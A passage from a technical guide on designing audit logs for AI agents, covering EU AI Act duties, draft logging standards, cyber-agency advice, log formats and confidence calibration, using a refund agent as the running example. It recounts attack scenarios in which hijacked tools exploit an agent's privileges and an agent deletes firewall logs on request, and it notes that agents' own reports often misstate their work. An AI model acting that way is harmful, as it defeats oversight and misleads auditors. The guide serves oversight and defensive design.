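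The Omnibus did not change the text of the articles on logging and human oversight. But the European Commission can limit some of these duties for product-related systems where product law already gives equal or better protection, and it must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess conformity, which does not make agents high-risk.

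A system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The exemption may be hard to apply to agents, because a company can replace an agent's language model without changing the agent's name, tools or permissions. A company that relies on the exemption needs a record of each replacement and a reason for not treating it as a significant design change.

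### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act first requires high-risk systems to be designed so that they can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An agent's own report of its actions would be unlikely to satisfy this requirement.

The second paragraph requires the system to be able to record events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may undergo a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose
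- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation.

The paragraph calls for a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" but names no fields, so the provider has to work out which events serve each purpose. For the instalment agent, the provider might record every new tool or permission, because these can change what the agent does. It might also store the agent's version with each credit decision, to compare refusals before and after an update. The shop would need records of blocked and failed calls to monitor the agent day to day. These are reasonable inferences from the purposes, but another provider could reasonably choose different events.

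Only the third paragraph contains a list of required information, and it applies solely to remote biometric identification. Such systems identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Their logs must show at least:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database that the system checked
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result.

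The instalment agent's provider could start from this list, but the list would be a poor template for an action log because it omits the tool the agent called, the values the agent sent and the result.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. The shop is a deployer if it rents a finished agent, and both provider and deployer if it builds one for its own use under its own name.

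Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise.

The condition about control affects any deployer that rents its agent from a provider. The provider may store the full record of tool calls and show the deployer only a list of completed tasks. The deployer then has to keep only that list, and the provider has to keep the rest. A deployer that expects to investigate complaints should settle in its contract how it can obtain the full record.

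Six months is a minimum, and it may be too short. Suppose the instalment agent refuses a customer on 10 January and the shop deletes the record on 11 July. If the customer complains of discrimination in September, the shop can no longer show what data the agent used. Because the shop must choose an "appropriate" period, it has reason to find out first how late such complaints usually arrive.

Financial institutions must keep these logs as part of the documentation that EU financial services law already requires. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office, which supervises certain AI systems directly, can order an operator to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. Operators therefore need a way to suspend scheduled deletion for particular records.

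The six-month rule does not apply to the ordinary refund agent. The shop's bookkeeping duties still cover the payments, and data protection law still covers the customer's details in the log.

### Monitoring and human oversight

Under Article 26(5), a deployer must monitor the high-risk system as the provider's instructions specify. It must also inform the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents, according to the European Commission's summary of *Article 26*. A financial institution subject to EU rules on internal governance meets the monitoring duty by complying with those rules.

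Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too readily, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The deployer has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. For remote biometric identification, at least two people must normally verify a match before anyone acts on it, so the log has to identify them.

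For other high-risk systems, neither Article 12 nor Article 14 of the Act expressly requires a record of who approved or overrode a decision, but an auditor cannot test a company's oversight without one.

### The two logging standards

Standards bodies are writing two documents to help providers that must comply with Article 12 turn its three purposes into a working log. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging for AI systems in general. prEN 18229-1 is a European draft written for the AI Act, and it refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its content. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes this split as deliberate, with the international standard providing the technical specification and the European standard linking it to EU law.

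Following a standard is voluntary. But once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a product that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider that uses another method has to demonstrate compliance without that presumption.

Neither document offered this advantage in June 2026. Voting on the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025) ended on 10 February 2026, and the text had reached the final-draft stage by early June. DIN, the German standards institute, now calls the international text "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" on its project page but still gives the European version the prefix for a final draft. The label alone does not prove that ISO has published the standard. The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging* (2026), went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, with publication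 planned for 30 May 2027. If CEN keeps to that date, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply the standard before their duties begin.

**ISO/IEC 24970.** The German electrical engineering association VDE summarised the standard's 2025 draft in *EU AI Act: AI system logging* (2025). Under the draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human oversight each trigger logging. The shop's record a2 involves all three. The refund call is routine operation, the policy engine's hold is automated monitoring, and employee E-12's approval is human oversight.

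Much of the information the draft lists for logging concerns errors. If a refund call timed out, the log would contain the error code and message, the severity and impact, and the state of the system. It would also record any retries, any fallback such as a voucher, whether anyone told the user, who took over and how the system recovered. The draft also lists timestamps, identifiers for the components involved, and user identifiers where privacy rules allow them.

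This emphasis suits technical failures better than wrong decisions. A refund of 600 euros instead of 60 may produce no error code. The shop would find the mistake only if the provider had added the amount and the approved limit to the log. The draft allows such additions because it imposes no fixed schema (a compulsory set of field names and formats). Its Annex A contains a sample information model that companies can adapt. The abstract of the final draft on StandICT.eu also mentions a "supporting information model" for use with a risk management system.

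Because of this flexibility, two companies can both follow the standard and still produce logs that no single program can read. An auditor who works with several shops would have to translate each shop's field names before comparing their refunds.

The draft requires companies to keep logs needed for legal purposes in persistent storage with secure backups, but it does not require them to keep every log indefinitely. Each company decides who may read, write or delete entries, but it may give a third party access only if that party has permission and can guarantee confidentiality, secure storage and eventual deletion.

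The draft European standard prEN 18229-1 defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, and a note adds that an expected change that fails to occur also counts. It therefore counts as an event if E-12 never answers an approval request. A harness that writes records only when something happens would miss this, so the shop needs a timer that creates a record when the answer is overdue.

According to CEN, traceability under Article 12 also means that the logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it still matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The log therefore needs some link to a version, even though Article 12 doesn't mention a version field.

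The provider decides how much to log by assessing the characteristics of each hazardous situation, meaning circumstances in which the system could expose people to harm. Some characteristics bring additional requirements. For example, if the harm is irreversible, the provider must keep the logs until the harm can be identified and attributed, which could take well over six months. The table of contents in CEN-CENELEC's copy of the draft also lists continual reassessment of the events to log, so the provider will need to review its selection after launch.

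In the draft, "harm" covers injury to health and interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only if it can lead to one of these. A discriminatory credit refusal could qualify, but a mistaken refund of 60 euros normally would not, although the shop would still want to find it.

### Advice on agents from six cyber agencies

On 1 May 2026, CISA, the US cyber security agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Unlike the AI Act and the two standards, the guidance deals specifically with agents built on language models. It is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry. Its recommendations are not legally binding, and it carries a disclaimer that it should not be treated as legal advice.

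The agencies recommend logging which tools an agent used, what information it retrieved and what results the tools returned, with the results in a form people can read. An organization can do this and keep machine-readable fields if it stores structured records and displays them on screen as sentences.

Each agent should have its own cryptographically secured identity, and operators should log changes to identities and privileges. But an agent's identity alone does not establish who was behind an action. In one of the agencies' invented scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit log looks legitimate because it attributes every action to a trusted agent.

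In another scenario, similar to the shop's, an agent that sorts customer support tickets receives its permissions once, at start-up. An attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component, exploits the stored permission and reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend a fresh authorisation check for every request. If the shop logged the result of each check with the refund it allowed, an investigator could see whether a current decision or an old one had authorised the refund.

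Human approval is more prominent in this guidance than in Article 12. ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency that published the document, and its partners advise operators to classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval before high-impact actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The shop's 50-euro limit therefore belongs in the policy engine, not only in the agent's instructions.

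The agencies also recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person review any request to delete log entries before it is carried out. In their example, a malicious employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it.

Under the guidance, several independent monitoring systems should check agents' reports against system logs, and operators should flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its behaviour. This advice is consistent with the studies of coding agents. The guidance doesn't specify how to match a claim to a log entry, so a company still has to design that check.

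The agencies recommend monitoring prompts, memory, internal reasoning and decisions as well as tool calls, which is difficult to reconcile with their warning that such logs grow very large and that repetitive entries hide useful signals. A sensible compromise would be to store the reasoning separately from the action records, so that the shop could delete the two on different dates. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A refund agent with a 50-euro limit can plausibly meet that description, but an agent with access to the whole customer database would be harder to justify.

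### Which fields each source names

"Left open" in the table means the source does not name the field, so the organisation decides. The ISO/IEC 24970 column follows VDE's summary of the 2025 draft, and the final text may differ.

| | AI Act, high-risk systems in general | AI Act, remote biometric identification | ISO/IEC 24970, as VDE summarises it | prEN 18229-1, from CEN | Six agencies, led by ASD's ACSC |
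|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | duty from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | duty from 2 December 2027 | voluntary | voluntary, still a draft | advice |
| Identity | left open | people who verify a result | components; users where privacy allows | people who review a biometric result | separate identity for each agent; changes to identity and privileges |
| Time | left open | start and end of each use | time stamps | period of use, for biometric systems | left open |
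| Input | left open | data that led to a match; reference database | left open | changes in input as possible events | prompts, tool calls, retrieved information |
| Human intervention | left open | people who verify a result | interventions trigger logging | people who review a biometric result | approval before high-impact actions, with no set log field |
| Confidence | left open | left open | left open | changes in the system's accuracy, but no value for each action | left open |
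| Reversibility | left open | left open | recovery steps after an error | irreversible harm extends retention | a basis for classifying actions, with no set log field |

None of these sources requires a confidence value for each action. Two mention reversibility, but as a reason to keep logs longer or apply stronger safeguards. A company can choose to add either field to its action records, but its documentation should not present the field as a legal requirement.

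A table matching a log format's fields to articles of the EU AI Act can easily blur the distinction between the purposes of logging and the data a log must contain. Two errors are quick to check for. If the table gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Article 12 duties, it predates the Omnibus or doesn't account for it. If it cites Article 12(2) as the source of a required field, it is wrong, because that provision lists purposes rather than data. Only Article 12(3) lists required data, and it covers only remote biometric identification.

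Official summaries also need checking against the legal text. In its short description of Article 26, the European Commission says that deployers must keep logs for at least six months, but omits the condition that the logs be under the deployer's control, the requirement that the period suit the system's purpose, and the exception where other laws provide otherwise. A deployer that set its deletion schedule from this description alone could keep some records too long and delete others too soon.

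## Choosing the fields of an action record

The law lets the shop choose most of its own fields, and the shop can choose them by asking which reader couldn't do its job without each one. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends a starting list of seven fields: a timestamp, identifiers for the trace, agent and session, an operation type, the reason for the decision and the outcome. These would help an engineer find a fault, but the list omits the amount, target and approver, which the shop's policy engine and auditor need.

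### Six groups of fields

The first group of fields identifies the agent, its version, the language model and the person on whose behalf the agent acted. If refunds double on a Tuesday, a manager with no version field can't tell whether that morning's update caused the increase. The model needs a separate field because a company can replace it without changing the agent's version number. The record also has to distinguish customer C-338, who asked for the refund, from the service manager, employee E-05, on whose authority the agent spends the shop's money. An investigator who found only C-338 in the record might conclude that the customer had authorised the payment.

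To put events in sequence, the investigator needs a record identifier, a session identifier, a time with its time zone and a parent record. Times alone may not establish the order, because two calls can overlap and two companies' clocks can disagree. Published formats use "parent" in two senses. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines the parent as the preceding record in the session, which helps to reveal a missing record. In the examples by Kühlewind and Birkholz, the parent is the event that prompted the action, which is more useful for tracing causes. A log can hold both in separately named fields.

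The action group holds a type, a target and the arguments. The dashboard needs a fixed list of types, and Sharif's draft supplies one with seven: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error and lifecycle. But a refund, an email and an order lookup are all tool calls, distinguished only by the tool's name, which is free text. If one team calls its tool "issue_refund" and another uses "refundOrder", a count of either name will miss the other team's refunds. The shop therefore needs its own second list that divides tool calls into finer types.

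Authority covers the permission the agent used, the rule the policy engine applied, its version, and the delegation chain. Without these fields, an auditor can see what the agent did but not whether it was allowed to. A delegation chain is the ordered list of people and agents through whom authority passed. If the refund agent handed its emails to a separate mail agent, the chain for record a4 would be E-05, then the refund agent, then the mail agent.

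Kühlewind and Birkholz propose a separate record for each handover, listing the giver, the receiver, the permission and its expiry time. In their illustrative records, an agent with permission to write to a calendar gives a sub-agent permission to send email. The agent may also have held an email permission that the examples omit. An auditor would have to ask about this, and could do so only because the log contained both permissions. Sharing the chain of handover records with an outside company would reveal everyone who took part earlier. To protect their privacy, Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier when a request leaves the organisation.

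The outcome field should record what the called system returned, including that system's reference number, which is R-9034 in the shop's case. If the agent fills in this field, the investigator has another self-report.

The last group, assessment, holds the confidence value, the reversibility class and the review flag. A reviewer with twelve held actions needs these fields to decide which action to open first. Each field contains a judgement, so it needs a note of who or what made that judgement.

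### Records written before and after the action

A harness can write a record before an action runs, once the decision has been made, or afterwards, once the result is available. Sharif's draft marks this timing in a "record_phase" field, with the values "pre_execution", "post_execution" and "concurrent" (for a record written while the action is running).

Suppose the shop's harness wrote records only after refunds had run. Blocked refunds would leave no record, so the log would look the same whether the policy engine had blocked forty refunds or had been switched off on a day when there were none to block. The log also couldn't show that a refund was approved before it was paid. If a single record written after the payment listed E-12 as approver, E-12 might have approved the refund at 10:09:40, or someone might have added the name that evening. Sharif added the phase field in the draft's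 second version, after outside developers had built software on the first. Under the first version, a log written entirely after the fact could meet every requirement and still contain no evidence that a check had prevented anything.

The revised draft requires a pre-execution record whenever any agent decides to deny an action or pass it to a person. For high-risk systems under the AI Act, it also requires one before every action that moves money or changes outside data, and expects a second record afterwards. The refund agent is not high-risk, so the shop could follow the draft by writing one record after each completed refund. It should still write one before and one after. The storage needed is small, since Sharif estimates 10 to 20 megabytes a day for 10,000 records.

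The label "pre_execution" proves little by itself, because the software that writes the record also chooses the label and the time. In Sharif's worked example, a record of a sanctions check is labeled "pre_execution" but gives the check's duration as 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known before the check finished. A program can search for such contradictions. A timestamp from an outside authority is stronger evidence. Sharif estimates that requesting one takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, a small delay for a refund that waited seven minutes for E-12.

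Even a genuine pre-execution record of a denial shows only that the engine decided to block the refund. To show that the block worked, the auditor also needs to check that the payment provider's ledger for the period contains no matching refund.

### The 60-euro refund as five records

The row for a2 in the simplified log summarizes five events. The first event appears below in JSON, a common text format for structured data. The date, the manager and the version numbers are invented.

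```json
{
  "schema_version": "1.0",
  "identity": {
    "agent_id": "refund-agent", "agent_version": "3.4.0",
    "model_id": "model-2026-01", "on_behalf_of": "E-05",
    "requested_by": "C-338", "recorded_by": "harness"
  },
  "sequence": {
    "record_id": "a2-1", "action_id": "a2", "session_id": "s-771",
    "parent_id": "a1", "time": "2026-03-02T10:02:19.140+01:00",
    "phase": "pre_execution"
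  },
  "action": {
    "type": "issue_refund", "target": "order-4817",
    "arguments": {"amount": 60.00, "currency": "EUR"}
  },
  "authority": {
    "permission": "refund.issue", "rule": "refund-limit",
    "rule_version": "7", "delegation_chain": ["E-05", "refund-agent"]
  },
  "outcome": {"status": "proposed"},
  "assessment": {
    "confidence": null, "confidence_status": "not_assessed",
    "reversibility": "not_assessed", "review": "not_yet_decided"
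  }
}
```

The other four records appear here with only the fields that change. In the stored log, each would also include the unchanged fields, so that a program could read any record without needing the others.

```json
{
  "sequence": {
    "record_id": "a2-2", "action_id": "a2", "parent_id": "a2-1",
    "time": "2026-03-02T10:02:19.165+01:00", "phase": "pre_execution"
  },
  "outcome": {
    "status": "held", "decided_by": "policy-engine",
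    "reason_code": "AMOUNT_ABOVE_LIMIT"
  },
  "assessment": {"review": "pending"}
}
```

```json
{
  "sequence": {
    "record_id": "a2-3", "action_id": "a2", "parent_id": "a2-2",
    "time": "2026-03-02T10:09:40.000+01:00", "phase": "pre_execution"
  },
  "outcome": {"status": "approved", "decided_by": "E-12"},
  "assessment": {"review": "approved"}
}
```

```json
{
  "sequence": {
    "record_id": "a2-4", "action_id": "a2", "parent_id": "a2-3",
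    "time": "2026-03-02T10:09:41.050+01:00", "phase": "concurrent"
  },
  "authority": {"authorization_record_id": "a2-3"},
  "outcome": {"status": "executed"}
}
```

```json
{
  "sequence": {
    "record_id": "a2-5", "action_id": "a2", "parent_id": "a2-4",
    "time": "2026-03-02T10:09:41.930+01:00", "phase": "post_execution"
  },
  "outcome": {
    "status": "confirmed", "source": "payment-provider",
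    "provider_status": "accepted", "refund_id": "R-9034",
    "amount": 60.00, "currency": "EUR"
  }
}
```

"Executed" here means that the harness sent the call to the payment provider. If no answer came, the log would stop at a2-4, and a second attempt could pay the customer twice. The amount in a2-5 comes from the provider's reply, because copying it from the request would hide a mismatch, such as the provider refunding 600 euros when the agent asked for 60. The record also keeps the provider's word, "accepted", rather than changing it to "paid".

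All five records share the action identifier a2. To count refunds, the dashboard has to count distinct action identifiers with a confirmed record, because counting records would show five refunds for one lamp.

### What the published formats contain

There is not yet an agreed set of fields for an agent's log. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* and the audit architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz are individual internet drafts, which anyone can submit to the IETF and which expire after six months unless renewed. The IETF has not adopted either as a standard. *Agent Audit Trail* has the heading "Standards Track", but this only indicates its intended status.

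**Agent Audit Trail** has twelve mandatory fields: record identifier, time, agent, agent version, session, action type, action detail, outcome, trust level, parent record, phase and a fingerprint of the preceding record, which links the records in a hash chain. The trust level runs from L0 to L4 and indicates how firmly cryptography establishes the agent's identity, so an agent at L4 may still have no permission to issue refunds.

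The model, a risk score from 0 to 1 and a "human_override" object are optional. The risk score is the agent's own assessment. Confidence is also optional, and the draft defines it only for the "decision" type, so a tool call has no standard field for it. None of the seven types has a field for reversibility. The "error" type requires a "recoverable" field, but it records whether the agent can continue working after the error.

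E-12's approval fits this format badly. The "decision" type is for the agent's autonomous decisions, and "human_override" is for a person who intervened in the action or overrode it. An employee who read the proposal and agreed to it doesn't clearly fit either type. Sharif's legal mapping also needs care, because the draft is dated 19 August 2026 but still gives 2 August as the date the AI Act's logging duties take effect, and it applies the Act's list for biometric systems to high-risk systems generally.

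**The audit architecture** handles approval better. It has four types of record, for actions, delegations, permission changes and interactions with people. A permission record holds the old and new states, the trigger (such as an approval) and the person responsible. An auditor could read these records in sequence and establish what the agent was allowed to do at 10:09:41. The sample action record has no outcome field, because the called service is supposed to record the outcome. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe their field names as placeholders. They leave real-time enforcement out of scope, so the design serves the auditor more than the policy engine.

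**AgentTrace** (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), a logging program for agents written in Python, divides what it records into three "surfaces". For the refund, the operational surface would hold the start, completion and duration of the refund function. The cognitive surface would hold the model's prompts, stated reasoning and any confidence estimate. The contextual surface would hold the web request to the payment provider. All three share a set of identifiers. The division is a sensible way to keep the model's words separate from observed events.

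It has gaps as an audit record. The operational surface stores summaries of arguments and results, and the paper describes no fields for permissions or approvals. AlSayyad and colleagues designed the program so that a logging failure never blocks the agent. That is right for debugging, but it would let a refund run with no record. The shop's harness should refuse to send a refund until the log has stored the approval, even though refunds will then stop whenever the log is down. The harness can be less strict about order lookups. The paper includes no measurements to support its claim of low overhead.

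**OpenTelemetry** is an open-source project that defines common names for monitoring data, so that different products can exchange it. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. For a tool execution, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require only the operation's name, plus an error type if the operation fails. They recommend the tool's name and the call identifier, and make the arguments and result opt-in. A shop that kept the default settings would therefore learn that a refund tool had run, but not for which order or how much. OpenTelemetry software normally sends a span after the operation has ended, so a span cannot serve as a pre-execution record.

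The company TinyFish points out in an essay that the conventions identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act. They are also unfinished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they still had "Development" status there and no official release. The shop could reasonably borrow the conventions' names for tools and calls, record which version it used and add its own fields for authority.

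| What the shop needs | Agent Audit Trail | Audit architecture (sample records) | AgentTrace | OpenTelemetry tool span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person on whose behalf | no field | yes | none described | no field |
| Amount of the refund | fingerprint of the arguments | not in the sample | summary of the arguments | opt-in |
| Rule or permission | optional, for decisions | permission and expiry | none described | no field |
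| Employee's approval | optional override field | separate record | none described | no field |
| What the called system returned | one of five outcomes, and a fingerprint | left to the service's record | summary | opt-in |
| Confidence | optional, for decisions | not in the sample | estimate, where the model gives one | no field |
| Reversibility | no field | not in the sample | none described | no field |

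### A fixed schema or a free one

With a fixed schema, every record has the same field names and permitted values, and a program can reject any record that breaks the rules. The same query then works for every agent in the company. AWS advises enforcing a schema, even a simple one.

The argument for a free schema is that nobody can foresee what agents will do next year. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), another individual internet draft, is designed to represent sessions from several vendors' agents. The draft, whose February version expired in August, fixes a few fields, such as a version and an identifier, and lets any software add others. A strict format would have to discard any data that one vendor records and another does not.

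Changing a fixed schema can also break the dashboards that rely on it. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to OpenTelemetry's AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. One of them replaced the attribute "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name". A dashboard that searched for the old name would find nothing in the new records, and its line would fall to zero even though the agents were working normally.

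For the shop, a fixed core with a free area beside it is the better choice. The core holds every field that a rule, a dashboard figure or an audit test uses. A new tool can record any other fields in the free area, and a field moves into the core, with a new schema version, once somebody starts counting it. One person should be responsible for the list of core fields, because otherwise nobody may move them and the free area may end up holding most of the data people rely on.

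### Full content or fingerprints

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short value computed from data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and any change almost certainly gives a different one. Sharif requires the log to hold fingerprints of inputs and outputs and forbids the raw versions. Birkholz and colleagues instead record in full the prompts, arguments, results and, where available, the model's reasoning.

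Privacy is the main reason to log a fingerprint of a message instead of its text. An email to a customer may contain an address, a medical reason for a return or a complaint about a neighbour, and if the log stored the text, everyone with access to the log could read it. Anyone who has the original email can still check it against the log by computing its fingerprint and comparing the two.

But a fingerprint can't be added up or compared with a limit. If record a2 held only a fingerprint of its arguments, the auditor could not tell whether the refund was above 50 euros, and so could not test the approval rule. Sharif's worked example, a payment of 500 pounds, has this problem because the record of the payment itself contains no amount. The amount appears instead in a field for the action's estimated cost, whose suggested components are computing, service calls and tokens. A dashboard that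 summed this field would add customers' money to the shop's computing costs.

Fingerprints also protect short values poorly. There are only 100,000 possible amounts between 0.01 and 1,000.00 euros. Anyone who knew the order number and the format could compute the fingerprint of each amount and find the match in well under a second on an ordinary computer. Mixing in a secret random value before computing the fingerprint prevents this, provided the shop stores the secret elsewhere.

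OpenTelemetry describes a middle course for production systems: store the content separately, under its own access rules, and put a reference in the record. The shop would keep the order number, amount, currency, approver and refund number in plain form in the action record. It would put the complaint and the email in a separate store and add a reference and a fingerprint for them to the action record. E-12 and an investigator can open the complaint and the email, but a dashboard user can't. The shop can also delete the email without losing the record of the refund.

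AWS prefers to remove personal data before anything reaches the log, reasoning that every later use of that data becomes a data protection problem. That is the safest choice for card numbers and passwords, but it might remove the words in the complaint that an investigator would need to see why the agent paid.

### Faults that spoil the counts

A log with every field described so far can still give wrong totals, often because a field that somebody will later want to count contains free text. If reviewers type their reasons for a hold, one might write "over limit", another "too high" and a third "> 50", and the dashboard will show three causes instead of one. Sharif's draft solves this for errors by requiring both a code for programs and a message for people. But it leaves the reason for a human override as free text, so an organization adopting the format would need to add a code.

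"Success" is the most misleading value. In Sharif's draft it means that the action completed as intended, but in a pre-execution record it means only that the action may go ahead. The six records in the worked example describe one payment, and all of them, including those for the start and end of the session, have the outcome "success". AgentTrace has a similar weakness because it records "complete" whenever a function returns without raising an error, so a refund tool that returned the ordinary text "card expired" would count as complete. A status such as "accepted by the payment provider" is longer but harder to misread.

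An empty field causes trouble when a program reads it as "no". *Template*, a decision-log schema for organisations that use Microsoft's Copilot Studio, includes a sample record in which human review is required but the review outcome is missing. The review may still be pending, or somebody may have forgotten to save the outcome. The permitted outcomes are approved, rejected, modified and not required, but not "pending". The sample also lists the action result as "Allowed", although the agent attempted no action. That field is mandatory and has no "not applicable" value, so whoever filled it in had to enter something untrue.

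The shop's records use "not_assessed", "not_yet_decided" and "pending" so that empty fields aren't misread. Suppose 40 refunds needed approval in one month, and the log shows 30 approved, 4 rejected and 6 with an empty approval field. A program that treats empty as "no" would report 10 rejections. One that ignores empty fields would report an approval rate of 30 out of 34, or 88%, and nobody would look for the missing six. With explicit values, the dashboard can show that four of the six are still waiting and two have no recorded decision, and someone can check whether those two refunds were paid.

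## Recording confidence

In the records of the lamp refund, the confidence field is empty. Suppose the agent had written 0.95 there before proposing the payment, and employee E-12 saw that number on the approval screen. E-12 would probably find it reassuring, but could not tell what was 95% likely. A confidence value states how likely a named proposition is to be true, and for a single refund there are at least four candidates:

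| Proposition | How it could be false for the lamp | What settles it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| A refund is the right action | The shop's rules call for a replacement | A reviewer who reads the complaint and the rules, at any time |
| The arguments are correct | The lamp cost 50 euros, or it belongs to order 4871 | A comparison with the order and the complaint, at any time |
| The call will succeed | The payment provider rejects the card | The provider's reply, within seconds |
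| The task is complete | The money never arrives, or the customer wanted something else | The provider's ledger and the customer's later messages, after days or weeks |

A refund of 60 euros on the wrong order can go through without an error, which would make the third proposition true and the second false. If the provider accepts 99 calls in 100, a recorded confidence of 0.95 is slightly too low for the call and may be far too high for the task.

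Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured how far two such numbers can diverge within the same runs. A small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, carried out household tasks in a text simulation with up to 50 steps. At every step it gave one confidence figure for the current action and another for the whole task. Across 512 runs, its confidence in the current action was too low at every step. Its confidence in the whole task was 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. A correction that fixed one figure would have made the other worse.

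The shop also can't get the confidence for a whole session by multiplying the confidence values for its actions. If a session succeeds only when all four of its actions are correct, and each action has a well-founded confidence of 0.95, multiplication gives 0.81. That is right if the errors are independent. But if every error comes from misreading one complaint, which makes all four actions wrong, the session succeeds 95% of the time. If the errors never coincide, it succeeds 80% of the time. In the household runs, multiplying the actual success rates of the first 20 steps gave 0.49, but 62% of runs completed those steps without an error.

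Published formats can require a confidence rating without defining what the confidence is in, as the Copilot Studio template *Decision Log Schema (Reasoning + Confidence)* does when it requires a band of High, Medium or Low for every decision. Bands also hide how far the stated confidence is from actual accuracy. A shop can count how many "High" refunds were correct, but it can't judge whether 85% is too few until someone has specified what share should be correct.

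### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to get a confidence figure is to have the harness prompt the model for one with each proposed call. This adds about one line of output and works with any model. But the figure is more text from the same model, and it tends to be a high, round number.

Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigned to each small piece of text it produced. Recording them takes almost no extra computation, but some model providers do not release them. They measure certainty about wording. In the email to C-338, dozens of phrases would have done equally well, so each has a low probability even if the agent would tell the customer the same thing every time. The digits of a refund amount leave less room for paraphrase, so a low probability there is more informative.

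A third method is to have the model propose the same action several times and measure how often the proposals agree. If eight of ten proposals are for 60 euros on order 4817, the value is 0.8. Ten proposals take roughly ten times as much computation as one. The harness must collect the proposals before executing any action, because repeating the whole session would pay the customer ten times. It also needs a rule for what counts as the same action. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries can return the same result, and that an identical call can return a different one after the data has changed. This method does not detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

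The shop can also pay for a separate checker, another run of a model that inspects the proposed action and returns a score. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents, reports that an ordinary review took 12.7 steps and cost $0.23 per task, while a review with instructions to hunt for bugs took 23.4 steps and cost $0.52. Checking a refund should need fewer steps than checking a software patch, but even a fraction of these costs matters if most refunds are for a few euros.

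### What to store beside the value

Each estimate needs the proposition, the source, the version of the method, the time, and later the true outcome. For the lamp, an estimate could look like this:

```json
{
  "estimate_id": "a2-1-c1", "action_id": "a2",
  "proposition": "arguments_correct", "value": 0.95,
  "source": "agent_stated", "method_version": "confidence-prompt-4",
  "model_id": "model-2026-01",
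  "estimated_at": "2026-03-02T10:02:19.120+01:00"
}
```

The proposition comes from a fixed list with written definitions, so that "arguments_correct" keeps the same meaning over time. The method version covers the wording of the request for a confidence figure, the number of repeated samples or the checker's instructions, since changing any of these can shift the values.

The time of each estimate matters because estimates change during a run. Kaddour and colleagues asked for forecasts a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each coding task. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast fell from 0.58 to 0.37 to 0.17, by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. A reader who saw 0.58 in one record and 0.17 in another might think the second task was much riskier, when the only difference was that its forecast was requested later in the run.

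The outcome goes into a separate record, because it arrives later and the original value should stay as it was:

```json
{
  "estimate_id": "a2-1-c1", "outcome": "true",
  "decided_by": "E-19", "decided_at": "2026-03-20T14:05:00+01:00",
  "evidence": ["order-4817", "complaint-4817"]
}
```

Here a second employee, E-19, checked the refund in a monthly sample without seeing the recorded confidence of 0.95. E-12's approval would be weaker evidence, since E-12 may have approved the refund partly because of that number. The sample should be random and include refunds with high confidence, or the shop won't learn how often those are wrong. The permitted outcomes are true, false and unknown. An agent's own claim that it finished the job counts as unknown, because such claims are often false.

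If the model provider releases token probabilities, the shop should store those too. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) calculates its confidence estimates from the probabilities at every step of a run, which can't be done from a log that keeps only a final figure.

### Calibration, worked on 1,000 actions

Confidence values are calibrated when they match the observed share of correct cases: of all the actions with a value of 0.8, 80% turn out correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts the actions into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and the share correct in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its size:

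ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |mean confidence in band b − share correct in band b|

N is the number of actions and n_b the number in band b. Suppose the shop has checked the arguments of 1,000 actions:

| Actions | Mean stated confidence | Share correct | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
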